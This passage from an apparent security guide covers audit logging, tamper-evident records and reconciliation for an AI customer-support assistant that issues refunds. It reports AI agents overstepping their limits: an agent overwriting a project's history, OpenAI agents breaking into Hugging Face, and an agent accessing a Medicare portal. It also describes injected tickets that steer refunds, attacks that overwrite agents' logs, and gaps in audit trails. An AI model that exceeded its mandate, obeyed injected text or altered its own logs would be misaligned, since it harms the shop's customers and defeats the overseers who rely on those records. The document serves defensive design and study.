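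People may also write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options quietly expand what the system trusts.

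An automated reviewer can judge requests that nobody anticipated, and it doesn't get tired. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent or a hostile document to persuade the reviewer, but it also means the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

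In an early evaluation, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

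The shop has only four tools, so narrow permissions can remove most of its approval prompts. It could add an automated reviewer that refers suspicious requests to staff, including requests the gate would otherwise allow. But the reviewer shouldn't be able to approve a request that the gate has referred to staff. A mistake by the reviewer could then delay a refund but couldn't release money that the gate would have held.

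## What should the log record about blocked and completed requests, and how is it used?

The shop's gate denies some requests, allows others and refers the rest to staff such as Aisha. If a customer disputes a refund months later, somebody will need more than one record to work out what the model requested, who or what decided on it, and whether any money moved.

### Three records of one refund

A refund can leave three kinds of record:

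- **Model trace:** the prompts, the tool results and the model's output. It can show that a ticket contained hidden text and that a refund request followed.
- **Decision record:** what the model requested, what the gate decided and under which rule.
- **Record of the external effect:** the payment service's entry for money it sent, or the mail server's entry for an email.

The trace is a poor substitute for the decision record and the payment service's entry. A model can write "I have refunded you" after the gate has denied the refund, or request a refund and never mention it to the customer. The payment service's entry is the best evidence that money moved, but it doesn't contain the ticket or the rule. The decision record links the ticket to the rule, but it can't prove that a payment went through.

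Disagreements between the records can show what went wrong. If the gate allowed a refund and the payment service has no entry for it, the request probably got lost. If the model told a customer about a refund that appears in neither of the other records, someone needs to write to that customer.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly argue in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events, while auditing an agent requires a link from the user's intent through delegation and authorization to execution.

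### The fields that join them

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated permissions, the session, and evidence of where the relevant content came from. The log should also record the decision and the result. The table shows how the shop could record the £900 request from the hidden paragraph and the £30 refund for the broken lamp.

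| Field | Blocked £900 refund | Completed £30 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 7041 | 7058 |
| User | Staff member 12 | Staff member 12 |
| Agent | Support assistant, version 3.2 | Support assistant, version 3.2 |
| Session | 210 | 214 |
| Operation and arguments | Issue refund: order 1175, £900, account ending 6031 | Issue refund: order 1182, £30, card that paid |
| Untrusted text the model had read | Ticket 5521 | Ticket 5530 |
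| Policy version and matched rule | Version 7: more than the order value (£40); account not on the order | Version 7: up to £50, to the card that paid |
| Decision and time | Denied by policy, 10:14:06 | Allowed, 11:32:40 |
| Approver | None | None needed |
| Outcome and time | Nothing sent to the payment service | Paid, reference P-88213, 11:32:41 |

The log should record the user and the agent in separate fields. Aisha, staff member 12, only asked the assistant to deal with a ticket. Without the agent field, a reader of the log might conclude that she tried to send £900 to a stranger.

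The log should record the policy version because rules change. The shop used to deny every refund to a new account, but later began referring such refunds to staff if the customer's card had expired. An auditor who finds one of these refunds denied in March and another approved in May needs the version numbers to tell a change of policy from a mistake.

The request identifier should also appear in the trace and in the payment service's entry. Matching entries by time is unreliable, because two £30 refunds can go out in the same second and the clocks on two servers may differ.

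Logs often omit the origin of the text that influenced a request. *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of agent security by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), includes a scenario in which a coding agent reads a hostile bug report, opens a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside address. Nobody notices for days, because each logged tool call looks normal by itself and no field connects the bug report to the file or the file to the outgoing message.

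The shop's design determines how precisely it can fill in this field. With the plain tool-call loop, the host can list every ticket the model had read before the request, but can't establish which one caused the request. Systems that track where each value came from, such as CaMeL and FIDES, can record the origin of the account number.

### Different kinds of blocked request

"Blocked" can describe at least six different events, and they call for different responses.

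| Kind | What happened | What an increase might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model declined and produced no tool call | More hostile tickets, or an overcautious model |
| Malformed call | The host rejected a call with a missing or invalid field | A problem after a change to the model or a tool |
| Policy denial | The gate applied a rule | Attacks, or a rule that is too strict |
| Human rejection | A member of staff refused the request | Attacks, or a gate that refers too many bad requests |
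| Approval timeout | Nobody answered before the request expired | Too few staff on duty |
| Sandbox refusal | The operating system stopped a process from reaching a file or address | A program trying to bypass the gate, or a wrong setting |

Suppose the number of blocked requests rises from 100 on Monday to 160 on Tuesday. If the extra 60 are malformed calls, a developer should look at Monday night's software update. If they are approval timeouts, the shop needs more people on the afternoon shift. Sixty policy denials that name the same bank account suggest an attack. A log with one "blocked" category would show the same increase in each case.

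Two of these events, model refusals and sandbox refusals, don't reach the gate. When a model refuses, there is no tool call for the gate to check, so only the trace contains the refusal. The host can record that a ticket ended without an action, but someone has to read the model's words to tell a refusal from a ticket that needed no action. Sandbox refusals appear in the operating system's log, and the shop should copy them into the audit log with the session number. Even one could be serious, because the process that reads tickets has no reason to contact the payment service directly.

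The log should distinguish between an expired approval and a payment service timeout. No money has moved if an approval expires, but a payment may already have gone through if the service takes too long to respond, so the log should record its outcome as "unknown" until someone checks.

### What a log of completed actions leaves out

The log should record denied requests as well as completed ones. Suppose a customer sends 20 hostile tickets. For each of the first 19, the model requests a refund above the order's value, and the gate denies it. For the twentieth, the model requests £45 on a £60 order, and the gate allows it. A log of completed actions contains only an ordinary £45 refund. If the log also includes the denials, staff can see 19 failed attempts from the same customer just before that refund, and can hold the customer's next one for review.

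The shop also needs to keep blocked requests so that it can estimate its false denial rate. A reviewer can take a random sample of these requests and count how many were legitimate. The shop can also use stored requests to test rule changes. Before raising the £50 limit to £60, it could apply the new rule to last month's requests and count how many would no longer go to staff.

A log without denials is also hard to interpret. There might have been no requests to block, or the gate might have failed and allowed everything.

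Log records are small, so saving storage is a weak reason to leave out blocked requests. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format for AI agents, estimates that 10,000 records take up about 10 to 20 megabytes. If the shop's assistant made 10,000 requests a day and the application wrote two records for each, a year of records would take up 7 to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full model traces can be much larger because each may contain long tickets and several rounds of messages.

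### Recording the decision before the action

For the £30 refund, the application should write its records in this order:

1. The gate decides and writes the decision record.
2. The executor confirms that the record exists, then sends the payment request.
3. The executor writes the outcome, with the payment reference and the identifier of the decision.

If the application writes a single record at the end and crashes just after the payment, the £30 has been paid but the audit log has no record of it. If the application writes the decision first, the log contains an allowed refund with no outcome. On restart, the application can look for such entries and check each one with the payment service, using the original payment identifier.

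Writing the decision first also provides better evidence about the gate. Sharif points out that a log written after the event can document what happened but can't prove that any check took place beforehand. The original version of his format, released in March 2026, allowed such logs. The August revision, which followed feedback from developers who had used the format, requires software to record a denial or a referral to a person before execution. For systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, it also requires a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the application, and expects a second record afterwards.

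However, a log entry marked as written before execution may have been written later. One of Sharif's example records, for a sanctions check that looks for a customer's name on government blacklists, is marked this way. Yet it includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check finished. This is probably a slip in the example, but the same error could occur in a real application. Independent evidence of when an entry was written has to come from outside the application.

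The shop also has to decide what happens if the log is unavailable. Refusing to pay refunds is safer, because otherwise an attacker could disable the log and then request refunds. But then a full disk could stop all refunds. A reasonable compromise would be to stop payments and emails but continue order lookups, storing their records temporarily on the application's own server.

### Three proposed formats

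The shop could invent its own fields, but a common format would make its log easier for outside auditors and standard software to read. Three recent proposals cover different parts of the problem.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists it as an individual submission, meaning no working group has adopted it. The August 2026 revision expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

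Chen and colleagues include an example audit entry in an appendix to their review. They describe it as illustrative and warn that nobody has validated it in production.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives developers common names for data about running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to models and tools. A span is a record of one timed operation, such as a single tool call. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so they could develop at their own pace, and had not made an official release by 21 August.

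The table compares Sharif's August revision, Chen and colleagues' example and OpenTelemetry's tool span as it stood in April 2026.

| Field | Sharif | Chen and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User the agent is working for | None | User identifier | None |
| Arguments | Digest only | Full text and digest | Full text, if the operator turns it on |
| Source of influencing data | Digest of the input | Trust labels for inputs and outputs | None |
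| Policy | Optional reference | Name and version | None |
| Decision | Success, denied or escalated, with optional reasons for a denial | Allow, deny or escalate | None |
| Approver | Optional, for a person who intervenes | None | None |
| Outcome | Separate record, linked to the decision | Same entry as the decision | Error type, plus the result if the operator turns it on |

OpenTelemetry's conventions suit debugging better than auditing. The tool span describes a tool's execution, so a refund that the gate denied might not produce one. Monitoring systems commonly keep only a sample of spans to save money, and a shop that kept one in ten would lose most of its refund records. Developers can add their own fields and turn sampling off, but then they are designing much of the audit log themselves.

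Sharif's format has the most detail on denials and timing, but its categories don't fully fit the shop. Its nine standard reasons for a denial include a revoked agent, a repeated request and a missing permission. None covers an amount above the order value, so the shop would have to add its own code, which the format permits. The outcome "timeout" means an action took too long, so an approval request that nobody answered would need another label. "Success" is also ambiguous, because it means the action was authorized in a record written before execution, but means the action worked in one written afterwards.

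The missing user field is a bigger problem, because an application could fill in every required field of Sharif's format without recording whose task the agent was doing. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person.

Storing only digests, the short fingerprints described earlier, also limits what a reader can learn from the log. Sharif's main example is a £500 payment that takes 1.21 seconds and produces six records. A reader can see that the payment passed a sanctions check and that a policy called "payment-policy-v3.2" applied. The amount appears only in a field meant for the estimated cost of the action, and the recipient appears only inside a digest. To find out who received the money, an investigator would have to look in another system.

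Chen and colleagues' example is the easiest of the three to use for tracing an attack, since it connects the user, the plan, the tool call and the labels on the data. But one entry contains both the decision and the outcome, so the application can't complete it until the action is over. (Their example of a policy rule does create a separate event at the time of the decision.)

There is little evidence about which log fields help investigators most. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, including 10 benchmarks, and found that none of the benchmarks measured how much an agent platform's audit records cover. A single analyst classified the papers, and another might have classified a few differently, but this is unlikely to explain why no benchmark was found to measure coverage.

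The shop could reasonably combine the proposals by using OpenTelemetry for performance data and the model trace, and keeping a separate decision log that has fields like those of Chen and colleagues and follows Sharif's two-record sequence. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the identifier of each tool call, and the shop could put the same identifier in the decision log.

### How many denials are attacks?

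Operators often want an alert whenever the gate denies a request, since a denial may be the first sign of an attack. But attacks are rare, so many of these alerts may be false alarms.

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 requests a day, of which 5 are attacks, and the gate wrongly denies 1% of legitimate requests. The number of false denials is

0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100.

Even if the gate stops all five attacks, they make up only

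5 / (100 + 5) ≈ 4.8%

of the day's denials. If each denial takes five minutes to investigate, the 105 denials take almost nine hours, so one employee would spend the whole day on them and find at most five attacks. That employee would probably also become less careful as the day went on. In the Anthropic study described earlier, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

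These figures depend heavily on the false denial rate. At 0.1%, there would be about 10 false denials a day, and attacks would make up to a third of all denials. At 36%, the rate Fokou measured with Parallax's classifier active for every type of action, there would be about 3,600 false denials a day, too many to search by hand for attacks.

The fields in the decision record can reduce the work of investigating denials. The shop might send an immediate alert only when a denied refund names an account that isn't on the order. If this is true of 4 of the 5 attacks and 3 of the 100 false denials, staff get seven alerts, four of them real. The missed attack is still in the log, where a weekly review might find it. Grouping denials by customer also helps, because 19 denials for one customer need only one investigation.

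Some events, such as a sandbox refusal or a payment with no matching decision, are rare enough in normal use that each one warrants an alert.

An attack that the gate allows won't trigger an alert on denials, so the shop also has to look for patterns in completed requests, such as one customer receiving far more refunds than others or a daily total that repeatedly ends just below the limit.

### Two incidents in 2026

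From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source.

Records of external effects could show that someone had entered Hugging Face's systems, but probably not why. To find out why, investigators need the agents' messages and reasoning, which are part of the model trace. This text is useful but not conclusive evidence, because a model's stated reasons may differ from what caused its behaviour.

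In the other case, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and people discovered the access only later. Such delays can occur because nobody recorded the access, because the record didn't stand out from normal activity, or because nobody looked. Better log fields help with the first two problems, but the third requires making somebody responsible for reading the log.

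The shop could limit its own delay by comparing payments with decisions every night. It would then take at most about a day to discover a refund that had bypassed the gate. If the shop compared them only for its annual accounts, an attacker could go undetected for up to a year.

### Personal data, retention and access

A detailed log is itself a target for attackers. The shop's model traces contain names, addresses and complaints, and sometimes bank details that customers typed into tickets. Anyone who can read the whole log can learn more than the assistant could from any single ticket.

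OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and outputs unless the operator asks for them. In production, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, with a reference in the log, so that the operator can set separate access rules. The shop's decision log would then contain the number of ticket 5521 but not its text. Developers could read the log to fix bugs, and only the few people who investigate fraud could open the ticket.

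Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records, which contain digests instead. Short, predictable data can be recovered from its digest by guessing, so Sharif's description of one of these digests as impossible to reverse is reasonable for a long document but not for data of this kind. Someone who has a refund's digest and knows the order, the amount and the bank branch has only the eight-digit account number left to guess. A computer that tests a million numbers a second would try all 100 million in 100 seconds. A keyed digest prevents this as long as the key stays secret, because nobody can compute the digest without the key.

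The log also contains information about staff. Sharif recommends using a pseudonym or a role to identify anyone who intervenes. A role such as "support staff" would protect Aisha's privacy, but nobody could tell which employee approved a refund. A pseudonym such as "staff member 12" is better, with the names kept in a separate list that only a few managers can open.

How long to keep each record depends partly on how long problems take to surface. If the shop deletes traces after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, the investigator has the decision but not the text that led to it. Keeping everything for years would increase the harm from a leak. Sharif suggests at least 12 months for high-risk systems and 6 months for others, though laws may set their own minimums. The shop could keep decision records for a year and delete most traces after three months, except those linked to a denial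 or a dispute.

Customers may also have a legal right to have their data erased. In Sharif's format, the application then replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the identifier, time and type of action (such as a tool call), but removes the content and changes the outcome to "success". If the customer behind the £900 request had the record erased, the denied refund would appear as a success in the shop's statistics. The shop could avoid this by keeping the original decision and reason in the tombstone, if they no longer identify anyone.

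### Hostile text in the log

Deleting an injected instruction from the assistant's input doesn't remove it from the log. The hidden paragraph in ticket 5521 may remain in the model trace for months, and other software may read it there.

The most obvious danger arises if the shop uses another language model to summarize each day's denials. If the summary covers the text of the tickets, the hidden paragraph could also influence this model, which reads records of many customers. The shop should treat it like any other model that reads untrusted text and give it no tools that can send email or issue refunds. Staff should check important claims in its summaries against the decision records.

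Hostile text can also imitate log entries. If the application writes its log as plain lines, a customer could include a line break in a ticket, followed by "11:40 refund of £900 approved by staff member 12". A reader might mistake the second line for a real entry. Structured formats such as JSON, which Sharif uses, prevent this if the application writes them correctly, because they encode the line break as part of the ticket's text. Sharif also requires software to check each record against the format before accepting it.

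The log viewer should display all stored text as plain characters, including any hidden as white text on a white background. If the viewer is a web page that displays tickets without converting special characters, a customer could insert code that runs in an investigator's browser. This is a serious risk because investigators often have more access than support staff.

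## How can anyone tell that the log is complete and unaltered?

An investigator who relies on the log needs to know that nobody has changed or removed an entry and that the application recorded every relevant event. In the shop, an employee might edit the name on an approval, an attacker might delete the records of a theft, or a developer's bulk refund script might pay customers without writing to the log.

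Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, so someone who checks it can detect a later change or deletion even if nothing prevented it. But it can't show that the log is complete, because an action that was never logged, such as a refund, has no entry to check.

### A chain of four entries

Tamper-evident logs are built from hashes. A hash is another name for a digest, the short fingerprint that binds an approval to a request. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. For the second entry, for example,

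h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁),

where H computes the hash. Here are four entries from the shop's log, with made-up hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer).

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of £900 on order 1175: denied | – | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Refund of £300 on order 1201: approved by staff member 9 | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | £300 paid, reference P-88240 | 9c07 | 5be2 |
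| 4 | Email to the customer on order 1201: allowed | 5be2 | d418 |

Suppose staff member 9 approved the £300 refund for a friend and later edits entry 2 to blame staff member 12. The edited entry has a different hash, say 71d9. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, 9c07, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

However, nothing in this calculation is secret. An employee who can write to the log file can edit entry 2 and then recompute the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, which produces a valid chain with a false entry in it. The shop's log grows by about 20,000 records a day, and a laptop could probably recompute a year's worth in under a minute.

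The employee could also delete entries 3 and 4. The two remaining entries still match each other, so the shorter log passes the check but no longer shows that the £300 went out.

Both tricks work because the person checking the log has nothing to compare it with. Preventing them requires a key that the attacker can't obtain or a hash stored where the attacker can't change it.

### Keys that the machine destroys

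Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a log whose key changes after every entry. The logging machine and a separate, trusted machine begin with the same secret key, A₁. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which is like a hash except that nobody can compute it without the key. The code covers the chain up to that point. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one,

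A₂ = H(A₁), A₃ = H(A₂), and so on,

and destroys the old key each time.

A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An attacker who takes over the machine just after entry 4 finds only A₅. To alter entry 2, the attacker would need A₂, which the machine no longer has. The trusted machine kept A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every code. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

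The changing key also makes it harder to hide a deletion at the end of the log. If the attacker removes entries 3 and 4, they can't continue the log from there, because the next entry needs a code made with A₃. They also can't add the closing record that ends a complete log, because it needs a valid code too. A log that stops without a closing record might still be the result of a crash. The shop could write a routine entry every minute, so that a log that stopped at 10:50 while the assistant kept working would look suspicious.

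Schneier and Kelsey are clear about the limits. After a takeover, the machine logs whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography also can't prevent anyone from deleting entries, which would take write-once storage such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. (They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.)

They also say that their scheme is worthwhile only if the logging machine lacks a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one. Otherwise, the logging machine can send each entry there immediately. The shop's assistant normally has to be online to work, so the shop could immediately send each entry to a separate log server that accepts new records but no edits.

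The scheme is also less useful in a dispute with the shop itself if the shop runs both machines. The trusted machine holds the first key, so whoever runs it could forge any entry and the log would still pass the check.

### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest and that outside auditors will check it. They store the entries in a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. If the hashes of the four entries above are a, b, c and d, then

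root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

The shop signs the root and publishes it. To prove later that entry 2 is in the log, the shop gives an auditor the entry and two hashes, a and H(c, d). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c, d), and checks that the final hash equals the published root. If anyone has changed even one character of entry 2, the two hashes won't match.

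This is called a membership proof. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes.

Twenty hashes of 32 bytes each take up 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's program produced a 3 KB proof, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

A membership proof shows only that an entry is in one version of the log. The shop could return to Monday's version, write a different account of the rest of the week, and publish a new root that is valid on its own. An auditor who kept the old root can demand an incremental proof, which shows that the new version contains every entry in the old one, unchanged. The shop can't produce this proof if it has rewritten entries that the old root covers.

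These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and they assume at least one honest auditor. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest shop could give each of them a different version of the log.

Speed shouldn't be a problem. The 2009 program processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have processed the shop's 20,000 daily records in about 11 seconds.

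The shop may want to delete old records because they contain personal data, but a deletion could look like a cover-up. Crosby and Wallach's method also lets a log's keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted.

### Depositing hashes with an outside party

Publishing can be as simple as emailing the latest root to the shop's accountant every night. If someone rewrites the March records in June, the new root won't match the one the accountant received in March. For organizations with several logging machines, Schneier and Kelsey suggest having the machines record one another's latest hashes. An attacker who rewrote one log would then have to alter the others too.

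Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several places to put the hashes.

| Where the hash goes | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the shop | The shop |
| A signed file | Whoever holds the signing key |
| A transparency log, which is a shared list that others can check | The operator of the list |
| A timestamping authority, which certifies when it received a hash | The authority |
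| A public blockchain | That the network keeps running |

They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If both sides of a possible dispute can agree on an outside party beforehand, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a blockchain when the sides haven't agreed on one. The shop and its payment service could easily agree on a timestamping authority, so the shop probably doesn't need a blockchain.

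### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues also built a recorder for AI agents that combines most of these techniques. It works in five steps.

1. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes a record that includes the request, the policy decision, any human approval and the result. It uses a standard byte format, because the same record with its fields in a different order would have a different hash.
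2. It adds the record to a hash chain.
3. After a fixed number of records, 100 in the main tests, it closes the batch and builds a Merkle tree from it.
4. It hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's final hash, so that a missing batch breaks the sequence.
5. It publishes the resulting 32-byte hash on a blockchain.

The contents of the records stay with the operator, who can encrypt each record with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive only the keys to those three. But anyone with the master key for a batch can compute all the keys in it, so a court that obtained the master key could decrypt the whole batch.

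The full system raised the typical time to write a record from 20.3 microseconds with ordinary logging to 47.6, and the record's size from 272 bytes to 512. These are increases of about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although Bindschaedler and colleagues report the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the increases. Closing a batch takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also has to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction.

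The estimated blockchain fees are $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The shop's 20,000 records a day would cost about 46 cents a day on the low-cost network or $1,377 on Ethereum. These figures combine measured usage with assumed prices, which can change quickly.

To test the protection, researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often each design detected the tampering.

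| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitute a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90% detection rate depends on which ten positions were tested. The chain missed only changes to the last entry, which was one of the ten, and would presumably have caught a change to any of the other 9,999. The Merkle trees caught changes to the last entry partly because 10,000 divides evenly into batches of 100, so every entry was in a closed batch. In a running system, the newest entries usually won't be in a closed batch yet.

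The bottom row is the most relevant to a capable attacker. If an attacker edits an entry and then recomputes all the hashes, neither the chain nor the trees can detect the change unless someone has kept an earlier hash elsewhere.

An attacker can therefore rewrite recent entries until the shop publishes the next hash. At the shop's average rate, a batch of 100 takes about seven minutes to fill. Batches of 10 would shorten this to less than a minute but raise the fees tenfold. The shop could also delay publication deliberately, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an outsider monitor whether the hashes arrive on schedule.

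The system explicitly does not aim to guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log contains no sign of it. If the shop's only copy of the records is lost, the published hashes can prove that a log existed but not what was in it. For future versions, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to disable the recorder secretly, but they haven't built it.

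### Agents that can overwrite their own logs

Many current agents lack much simpler protections. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a plain log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. They attacked four open-source agents and, only by exchanging messages with them, could tamper with the logs of three (OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw). They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so these results don't show how reliably the attacks work.

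Nanobot resisted the attack, although Pirch and colleagues rate it as having no log protection of its own. Its sandbox, which they had switched on as its documentation recommends, may have stopped the attack. They also evaded the security audit features of OpenClaw and NemoClaw. OpenClaw's audit looked for a dangerous command in one layout and missed the same command in others.

They recommend letting only the agent's host program write to the log, and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. Linux has a setting that lets programs add to a file but not change its existing contents. In the shop, the gate and the executor should write the log, and the process that reads tickets should have no access to it. A hash chain is no substitute for restricting access, because an agent that can overwrite the file and run programs can also recompute the chain.

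### The Copilot logging gap

Even a log that nobody can alter may omit important events. Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's files on an employee's behalf, and Microsoft's audit log should show which files it opened. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a product that used this log and noticed that some entries were wrong. Copilot sometimes gave him information from a file without the log showing that it had opened the file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

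Korman describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* says more specifically that an audit event recorded the exchange with Copilot but didn't include the name of the file. The gap didn't give employees access to any new files, because Copilot can only open files they already have permission to read. But it could hide which files they had read, which is still serious for a company trying to find out whether a departing employee had read its confidential plans.

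Korman reported the problem on 4 July and had noticed by 10 July that Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros later tested Copilot and found that new audit records listed the files.

The dispute was over whether to tell customers. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", which is less serious than "critical", and declined to give it a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Korman quotes Microsoft as saying it declined because the fix would reach customers automatically. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it did not plan to disclose the flaw.

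Korman objected that companies needed to know their existing logs might be incomplete, especially companies that rely on those logs to comply with health data laws. He also reported that the gap could appear by chance and that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed it a year earlier.

This account of Microsoft's position comes from Korman, who doesn't estimate how many records had gaps. But his objection seems right, because an automatic fix corrects only new records, and a customer investigating an incident from June needs to know that the June records may be missing file names.

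A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the problem, because nobody had altered the records after Microsoft's software wrote them. When Copilot opens a file, Microsoft records a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access by the employee. Korman thinks this is correct, but it left no separate file-access entry to compare with the incomplete Copilot entry.

### Records lost when programs write at once

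Records can also go missing without an attacker. Jing tested several programs writing to the same log file at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines came out damaged.

Jing then made each program lock the file, write its record in one operation, and confirm that the record was on the disk before releasing the lock. After this change, no records disappeared in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which is unlikely to matter to a shop that handles a few requests a minute.

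These results come from one Windows computer, and the shop would probably lose fewer records because its programs would rarely write at the same moment. But losses would be most likely when the assistant is busiest, which could be during an attack. The losses are also easy to miss in testing. The log was complete in Jing's main benchmark, which handled one request at a time.

The program that read Jing's log also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so the shop should count such lines and investigate any that appear. The shop should also number each request before writing its record. If the log then goes from 7042 to 7044, a reader can tell that a record is missing.

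### Reconciliation with outside records

None of these methods can reveal a refund that never passed through the gate. The shop can find one through its nightly reconciliation, which matches the payment service's list of refunds with the decisions in the log by request identifier, amount and account. Suppose that on one day the payment service lists 212 refunds and the log contains 214 that the gate allowed or staff approved.

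| Result of the comparison | Refunds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| In both, with the same details | 209 | Normal |
| In both, with different details | 1 | The executor sent something other than the approved request, or someone edited the log |
| Payment service only | 2 | A refund bypassed the gate, or its record is missing |
| Log only | 4 | The payment is still pending, or the request got lost |

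The totals differ by only two, but seven refunds need an explanation. If the two unlogged refunds had been offset by exactly two lost requests, the totals would have matched despite the discrepancies. Many discrepancies will be harmless, such as a refund approved at 23:59 and paid at 00:01, so the shop should check unmatched refunds again the next night before investigating them.

The comparison has to be independent of the system it is checking. If the payment list passed through the assistant's host program, an attacker who controlled the host could remove the stolen refunds from both the list and the log. A separate computer should download the list directly, with a credential that can't issue refunds. Someone who doesn't approve refunds should review the discrepancies, or staff member 9 could dismiss discrepancies involving his own refunds.

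Reconciliation also covers the period after an attacker takes over the logging machine, which Schneier and Kelsey's scheme can't protect. The attacker can then write false entries, but the payment service still has its own record of each payment. The attacker would have to invent a plausible decision for every theft, and an investigator could check those decisions against the tickets and orders.

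Other actions are harder to reconcile. A mail server's log can confirm that an email went out, but it may not contain the text. Order lookups don't involve an outside service, so the shop's order database would need its own access log. Office 365 for IT Pros lists two other sources of information about Copilot's activity in Microsoft 365: compliance records in employees' mailboxes and an interface for retrieving past interactions. Both also come from Microsoft, so they may share some of the audit log's gaps.

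For actions on the shop's own computers, the operating system can provide the second record. Pirch and colleagues needed reliable evidence of whether their attacks had worked, so they used a monitor in the core of the operating system to observe events such as file writes, regardless of what the agent reported. By default, the monitor followed only one process and could have missed actions by other processes that the agent started, so the team extended it to cover them.

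Denied requests don't appear in the payment service's records, so reconciliation can't show whether the log contains them all. The shop can compare the decision records with the tool calls in the model trace, although an attacker who controls the host could alter both. The shop could also send the gate a harmless test request at a random time each day, such as a £1 refund to an account that belongs to the shop but isn't on the order. The gate should deny the request, and the denial should appear in the log. If the gate approves the refund by mistake, the £1 goes back to the shop.

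## How is the separation tested, and what have the tests found?

A daily £1 test refund can show that the gate is running and that its denials reach the log. But the shop has to attack its own assistant to learn how its controls would hold up against an attacker, and give the assistant ordinary work to learn how often they would get in the way of honest customers.

### What a test has to measure together

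Testers need several measures from the same setup, because an assistant that refuses everything or has crashed has an attack success rate of zero.

| Measure | Example in the shop | Why it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of hostile tickets that lead to a payment to a stranger | The assistant may be doing nothing at all |
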